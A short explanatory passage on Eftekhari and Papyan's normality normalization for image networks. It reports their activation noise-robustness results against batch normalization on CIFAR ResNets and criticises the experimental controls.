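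To measure noise robustness, Eftekhari and Papyan added noise to the activations of one layer in trained networks and recorded how much the activations of later layers changed. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet18, noise in the first layer changed the seventeenth layer's activations by 100% of their size with BN and by 21% with normality normalization. On CIFAR-100, the changes were 192% and 39%. Normality normalization produced the smaller change in every pair of layers tested except one in a ResNet34.

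These figures measure changes in activations, not accuracy, and a large change in activations may leave the predicted class the same. The networks with normality normalization had also trained with the same kind of noise, while those with BN had not, so the test cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the normal distribution. A BN network trained with equal noise would be a better control, and a network without normalization would show whether the new layer recovers robustness that BN had removed.

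Eftekhari and Papyan leave adversarial robustness to future work. They suggest that resistance to Gaussian noise throughout a network might help against attacks, but note that their theory covers only the distribution of the activations. An attacker who knows the weights can choose a perturbation that random noise would almost never produce.
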